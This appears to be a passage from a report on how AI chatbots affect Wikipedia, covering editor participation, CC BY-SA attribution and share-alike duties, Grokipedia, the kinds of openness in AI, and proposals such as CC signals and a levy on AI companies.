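Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is the most worrying precedent. Several studies found that participation there dropped after ChatGPT's launch. But questions on Stack Overflow are contributions, so the site loses one whenever a programmer asks a chatbot instead. Wikipedia can lose many readers before it loses an editor, because reading an article adds nothing to it.

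Fewer editors would probably mean slower updates and more uncorrected errors, though AI could make up for some of that. Meehan told Smallbones that AI can help editors find vandalism and spare them repetitive tasks that may lead to burnout. Wales doesn't trust AI to edit articles, but he thinks AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. But AI makes more work for editors too. Meehan said machine-generated content can increase the pressure on volunteers. Chatbots that repeat Wikipedia's facts incorrectly also add errors to the outside sources editors rely on.

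The last step, from worse articles to worse AI answers, is plausible but untested. Lyu and colleagues warn that a decline in contributions could degrade the data on which companies train future models. If so, AI companies have a selfish reason to keep Wikipedia healthy, but that reason may be weak for any single company. A company that answers a question itself keeps the user's attention, while its competitors share the harm from any later damage to Wikipedia.

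## Attribution, share-alike and openness in AI development

Wales has complained much less about AI answers that lack links back to Wikipedia than about server costs. He thinks AI companies are getting better at citing their sources but still have room to improve, according to *How the Most Trusted Page on the Internet is Tackling AI* (2026), the marketing agency 97th Floor's summary of a conversation with him.

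At a July 2026 panel at Wikimania, the yearly conference of Wikipedia's volunteers, Wales was asked what challenges AI posed (transcript in archive.tw, 2026). He named the fall in visits, the load from scraping and the flood of machine-written "slop". He did not list missing credit, though he did say that search engines now try to keep visitors on their own pages. Netha Hussain, a physician on the same panel who edits medical articles, said missing credit was the biggest problem she faced as a volunteer. She adds citations to articles, but people who read the same sentences through an AI model don't see the citations.

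Wales also described a problem that better links won't solve. Someone who used to look at three or four Wikipedia articles a month may soon look at none, while an AI agent on their computer reads fifty for them. Even if the agent cites every article, Wikipedia can't ask that person for a donation if they never open one.

The Foundation is more insistent about credit. In a November 2025 blog post, it asked AI companies to credit the volunteers whose work appears in AI answers and to use its paid service instead of scraping, Dataconomy reported. TechSpot summarised the requests as attribution and financial support. The Foundation also appealed to the companies' self-interest, asserting that answers become "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable" when developers leave Wikipedia out, according to The Decoder's *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on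 its content*. *Mining the commons* attributes an appeal made that month to Wales, but this post came from the Foundation.

Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Foundation presented a strategy at Wikimania to stop the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots. Lane Becker, who negotiates with AI companies for Wikimedia Enterprise, gave his personal view on the panel of how hard that could be. When a moderator asked whether attribution could become a term in the contracts, he talked instead about bargaining power, and said the Foundation has very little of it where money is concerned. He called the free licences "our greatest strength and our greatest weakness".

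### When the licence requires credit

AI companies may not be legally required to credit Wikipedia. CC BY-SA requires attribution, but Creative Commons explains in its guidance on AI training that the licence's terms apply only where a company needs permission under copyright law. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. If an exception such as American fair use already allows the copying, the company doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions.

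Even a company that needs permission must meet the attribution and share-alike conditions only when it shares the text, or an adaptation of it, with the public. Copying articles into a private training collection does not count as sharing. In a summary of the guidance, Creative Commons (2025) wrote that copyright often permits AI training, and that a stricter licence is therefore not an effective way to prevent it. However, laws differ between countries, and some courts have not yet ruled.

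The effect of these rules depends on what the AI system does. Suppose a chatbot learned in training that Paulina Lebl-Albala, the Serbian writer mentioned earlier, was a literary critic. It can repeat this without crediting anyone, because nobody owns the fact. Its maker could still credit the training datasets it knows about. However, Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) notes that crediting individual parts of those datasets "can be challenging".

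Now suppose the chatbot reproduces a paragraph of her article nearly word for word. Engineers call this memorisation, and Creative Commons says the only way to detect it currently is to find outputs that are substantially similar to the original. Not every case infringes copyright, and a sentence or two might be fair use. But the company probably needs permission to reproduce a long passage, and the licence grants it only with attribution. If the chatbot has changed the wording enough to make an adaptation, share-alike applies too. The company could argue that it showed the paragraph to one user and not to the public, but that defence is weak if anyone who asks gets the same paragraph. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) lists safeguards against such copying among the factors a legal analysis may consider.

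Only the editors who wrote the paragraph could sue over it. They are unpaid, often pseudonymous and unlikely to sue OpenAI, so the condition is weaker in practice than its wording suggests.

A search summary that paraphrases the article and links to it is safer for the company. Such links can be quite precise, as in Creative Commons' example of Anthropic's Claude, which can add clickable footnotes to its answers. If the summary takes only facts, the licence requires nothing, not even the link. If it stays too close to the article's wording, the link meets most of the attribution condition, but the company should also link to the licence, say that it has changed the text and release the summary under CC BY-SA.

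### Grokipedia

The attribution and share-alike conditions apply most clearly to Grokipedia, because Elon Musk's company xAI publishes adapted versions of whole Wikipedia articles there. When it launched in October 2025, some of its pages carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia under CC BY-SA 4.0. Such a notice largely satisfies the licence if it links to the original article and xAI lets others reuse the adapted text on the same terms. A page that follows Wikipedia's wording as closely without a notice would breach the licence. The licence doesn't require xAI to pay anyone or ask Wales for permission.

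Wales objects to aspects of Grokipedia, Musk's rival to Wikipedia, that the licence doesn't regulate. In *Jimmy Wales*, an interview by Thoma (2026) for Fortune Greece, he said "We don't know how the content is produced", or what data and instructions its AI has been given. He added that the result seems to match some of Musk's own political views. He also told Bloomberg that Grokipedia was a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia, according to *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From Musk's Grokipedia* (Sen and Strumpf, 2026). Neither comment is about copying. The New York Times reports that Grokipedia has no public edit history. The licence requires xAI to say that it has changed an article, but not to publish a record of each change and the reason for it.

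Grokipedia gives readers another reason to want attribution, besides rewarding volunteers. A study quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* found that the Grokipedia articles that differ most from Wikipedia's cite news sources that lean further to the right, mainly in entries on politics, history and religion. If chatbots begin to rely on Grokipedia, users will need to know which encyclopedia an answer came from.

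### Open text and open models

Supporters of "openness" in AI can mean very different things by it:

- Open content is text that anyone may reuse, such as Wikipedia's articles.
- An open-weight model is one whose internal numbers anyone can download. Its maker may keep the training data and the code secret.
- Open-source AI has no single agreed meaning. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition asks for the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data itself.
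- Open training data is a collection that outsiders can inspect and use. Wikipedia's database dumps qualify, even when a company trains a closed model on them.

Free text can therefore go into a product that nobody outside the company can examine. *Share Alike and ML*, a University of Amsterdam study by Szkalej and Senftleben, says many projects rely on share-alike to prevent this kind of misappropriation. On the strictest reading in Creative Commons' guidance, a company that publishes a model based on share-alike text has to release it under the same licence. But this condition depends on publication, so applying it would be hardest on the more open developers. A company that releases its weights might have to comply, while one that keeps its model on its own servers and sells only the answers would not be sharing the model.

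There is little evidence of what Wales thinks about open-source AI or how governments should regulate it. In February 2023 he told open-source software developers in London that "misguided regulators" were threatening the open internet, according to TechInformed's *The Jimmy Wales interview*. He was talking about Britain's Online Safety Bill, which he feared would impose rules designed for Facebook and Twitter on volunteer-moderated sites. He called ChatGPT "a lot of fun" but said its makers couldn't yet get it to tell the truth. In November 2025 he described authoritarianism and regulation as a bigger threat to the web than AI. In an undated interview, ff.co's *Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales*, he said he expected "struggles against inappropriate regulation and censorship" as AI spreads. Neither these remarks nor his belief in free encyclopedia articles establishes whether he would regulate open-weight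 or open-source models differently from closed ones.

### What reusers owe in return

People who support free licences disagree about what a company owes if it follows their terms. Molly White's *Wait, not like that* (2025) is named after the reaction of people who give their work away and then dislike how it is used, such as a Wikipedia editor who finds an article on sale in an e-book. White understands the reaction but advises against responding with stricter licences. No licence can exclude every use an author might dislike and still be free, and AI companies already train on works whose owners have reserved all rights. Paywalls and registration forms also keep out people the author wanted to reach. White doesn't think it matters whether a child learns about compound interest from a Wikipedia editor's work directly or through ChatGPT.

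She does object to companies that wear out the projects they depend on. She argues that they should pay for the load they cause and credit their sources, and said in March 2025 that most were failing to do so. Her complaint that they treat attribution as "a permanently unsolvable problem" is fair when chatbots look things up, but less fair when they rely on facts learned in training.

White doesn't expect the companies to improve on their own, so she suggests union-style collective bargaining, with agreements based on contract and labour law. But the volunteers seem to have little to bargain with, because they cannot take back text they have already licensed, and if they went on strike, ordinary readers would suffer too. Becker has run into the same difficulty in negotiations, where he finds that people dislike paying for something "when you have already given it to them for free".

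Some supporters of open access are wary of asking for anything in return. At Wikimania, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described small AI agents that trace every claim to a source and send something back to the projects they read. Chris Albon, who runs machine learning at the Foundation, said it could hypothetically force all agents to do this, but he wouldn't want it to. He regards Wikipedia as a gift and would not refuse it to someone whose agent can't give back, though he doesn't think this entitles large companies to "burn down our servers". Tang agreed that giving back should not be compulsory. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *What AI Asks of Open Access* (2026), Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance considers it a failure of values for libraries and archives to demand compensation or make access conditional on their control.

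Others think the open movement has been too generous. In Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026), a lawyer who spent years in the movement argues that it undervalued "boundaries around reuse". On the panel, Ilario Valdelli of Wikimedia Switzerland compared Wikipedia to a spring that anyone may drink from, until someone pipes the water away to cool a data centre. But he said that giving back was not mandatory.

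### CC signals and the proposed levy

Creative Commons has tried to find a middle way with CC signals, a June 2025 proposal that would let people attach requests to their work for AI developers to follow. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft offered four requests, and a creator could choose up to two. One was for credit, including links in chatbot answers. Two were for contributions in money or in kind, either to the creators or to the wider system of shared work that the developer benefits from. The last would limit use to open-source AI, and creators could decide whether free weights were enough or the development tools had to be open source as well.

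The main problem was that developers could ignore the requests. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that its community said signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". The organisation had also considered changing its licences, but they deal only with copyright, and anyone who adds further restrictions can no longer call a work CC-licensed. Creative Commons met other open-knowledge organisations in Chicago in November 2026 to work on a first legal tool. On its *cc signals* page, it now promises a test version in early 2027, after originally planning for November 2025.

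A legal tool may have more force than a request, but it can do little about existing articles. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions about CC Signals* objects that one of the Creative Commons licences already allows unlimited reuse for any purpose, and that the licences are irrevocable. Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, sets conditions on reuse, so the first objection applies to it less fully, but no signal can withdraw the permissions it has already granted. Creative Commons concedes that the disagreement may be "irreconcilable" between supporters who see any control beyond copyright as a betrayal and those who see it as an imperative.

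*Mining the commons*, the 2026 article in Internet Policy Review, would put the obligation on large companies instead of attaching it to each work. Khattar and Kostakis, its authors, call mass scraping "legally fine, but not ethically", because volunteers cannot permit use for the public good and refuse it to corporations. They propose a "multi-stakeholder settlement":

- AI companies would make long-term contracts and pay a levy that depends on how much they use.
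- Governments and international bodies would recognise projects like Wikipedia as public infrastructure and help to finance them.
- Philanthropists would fund the organisations' running costs, not just one-off projects.

The Foundation would reserve some of the AI companies' money for smaller language editions and limit how much of its budget any one company could supply.

This would make Wikipedia's income steadier, but under the licence the Foundation could charge the levy only for use of its servers, as it does now through Enterprise, not for the text itself. A government could raise the same money through a tax without changing the licence.

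Khattar and Kostakis also worry that Wikipedia could become dependent on a few AI companies. This is not close to happening, because Enterprise's total revenue equals only about 4% of the Foundation's budget. Google's contract dates from 2022, so the surge in scraping did not drive the Foundation to start selling access, contrary to what they suggest. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the Foundation gave no financial details when it announced its new partners in January 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

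Wales's position is closest to White's. At Wikimania he said that giving up free content because of AI would be like writing clickbait headlines to attract visitors, which Wikipedia also refused to do. Reuters' *Wikipedia founder Wales wants Big Tech to pay for training AI* describes him as seeking payment for "training access", but he told Thoma that Wikipedia doesn't charge AI companies for its data and couldn't under its licence. That rules out a fee for the text itself, but not a government tax or a levy on heavy traffic. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on either of these, on CC signals, or on whether share-alike should extend to AI models.
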